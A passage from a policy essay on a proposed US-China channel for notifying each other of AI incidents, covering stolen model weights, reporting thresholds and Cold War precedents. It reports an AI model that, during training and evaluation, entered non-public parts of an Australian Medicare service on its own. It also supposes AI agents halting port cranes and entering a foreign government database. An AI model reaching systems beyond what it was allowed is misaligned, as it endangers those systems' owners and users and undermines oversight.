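In Beijing, the duty officer has to get the notice to the port operator, the regulator and the military. The military matters most, since its officers may already be discussing whether the United States has begun an attack. Norway's 1995 notice of a rocket launch got lost at this stage in Moscow. The Chinese officers would also have to believe the notice. They could test it by blocking one of the listed addresses and seeing whether the intrusion weakened, and that is a good reason for the Americans to put up with the annex.

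### Stolen models and near misses

A theft would be much harder to report. Suppose someone copies the weights of an American company's best model, and investigators can't tell whether the thief is a criminal gang or a Chinese intelligence service. If American officials notified Beijing, they would either reveal to the government behind the theft that it had been detected or alert a rival government that the weights had been stolen and were worth looking for. The IAPS proposal includes thefts by third parties and excludes clearly adversarial acts by states, but in the first hours nobody may know which kind of theft it is. American officials would probably wait to notify Beijing, perhaps rightly.

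Once the weights were on the open internet, the United States would have less reason to withhold a warning from China, because China could get them anyway and would have its own reasons to fear what criminals might do with them. The channel might then help both governments warn hospitals and banks. The warning would still come late, since neither government could recall the copies.

Another difficulty is where to set the threshold for a notice. Karson and Koh define an incident as an event that endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. OpenAI has said that during internal training and evaluation in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. The company reported no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. Under Karson and Koh's definition, this would not have required a notice.

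If the same model had entered a Chinese government database on its own, though, Beijing might well have called it espionage. A threshold based on harm misses harmless events that look hostile, which are the ones where an explanation would help most. The two governments could also agree to send a warning whenever an AI system from one country enters the other government's computers without permission. American and Chinese intelligence agencies would presumably want an exception for systems they had sent there on purpose.

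### Is a channel that limits nothing worth having?

Lonergan points out that the channel would not slow either country's AI development, change the balance of power or include any enforcement or verification. She therefore says it isn't arms control and compares it to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War. Someone who fears that companies will lose control of their models could fairly object that the channel only changes how governments report accidents. Trump has resisted calls to slow down, and Bessent said in the CNBC interview that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

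A timely notice could prevent a harmful reaction to an accident, even though it would do nothing about the accident itself. In the port example, the agent stops some cranes for a day. If Chinese officers mistake this for an attack and shut down an American port in return, the damage grows, and American officers then have a real attack to answer. EconoTimes reported that Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, also thinks a technical event could be misread as an attack, but warns that the countries have no shared criteria for when to give notice or how to respond.

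That is a good enough reason to build the channel, since it would cost little and neither side would have to give up anything important. The channel would not help if the agent were too capable for anyone to stop, and it might let both governments claim progress on AI safety while they kept racing each other on AI.

The lack of limits could also weaken the channel in a more practical way, by leaving it with few messages to carry. Most of the NRRC's messages came from treaties that required them, while its cyber notices, the closest precedent for AI incidents, were rare. If a line carries only four or five messages a year, officials may forget to check it, or a government can suspend it without missing anything.

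Karson and Koh want regular non-emergency exchanges for this reason. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested to EconoTimes that the countries could begin by sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information. They could also agree on a few notices that each side must send in advance. For example, either navy could announce the time and area of a test of autonomous boats near the other's ships a day ahead. The 1988 agreement on missile launches would be a reasonable model, and a navy planning such a test would already have all the information needed for the notice.
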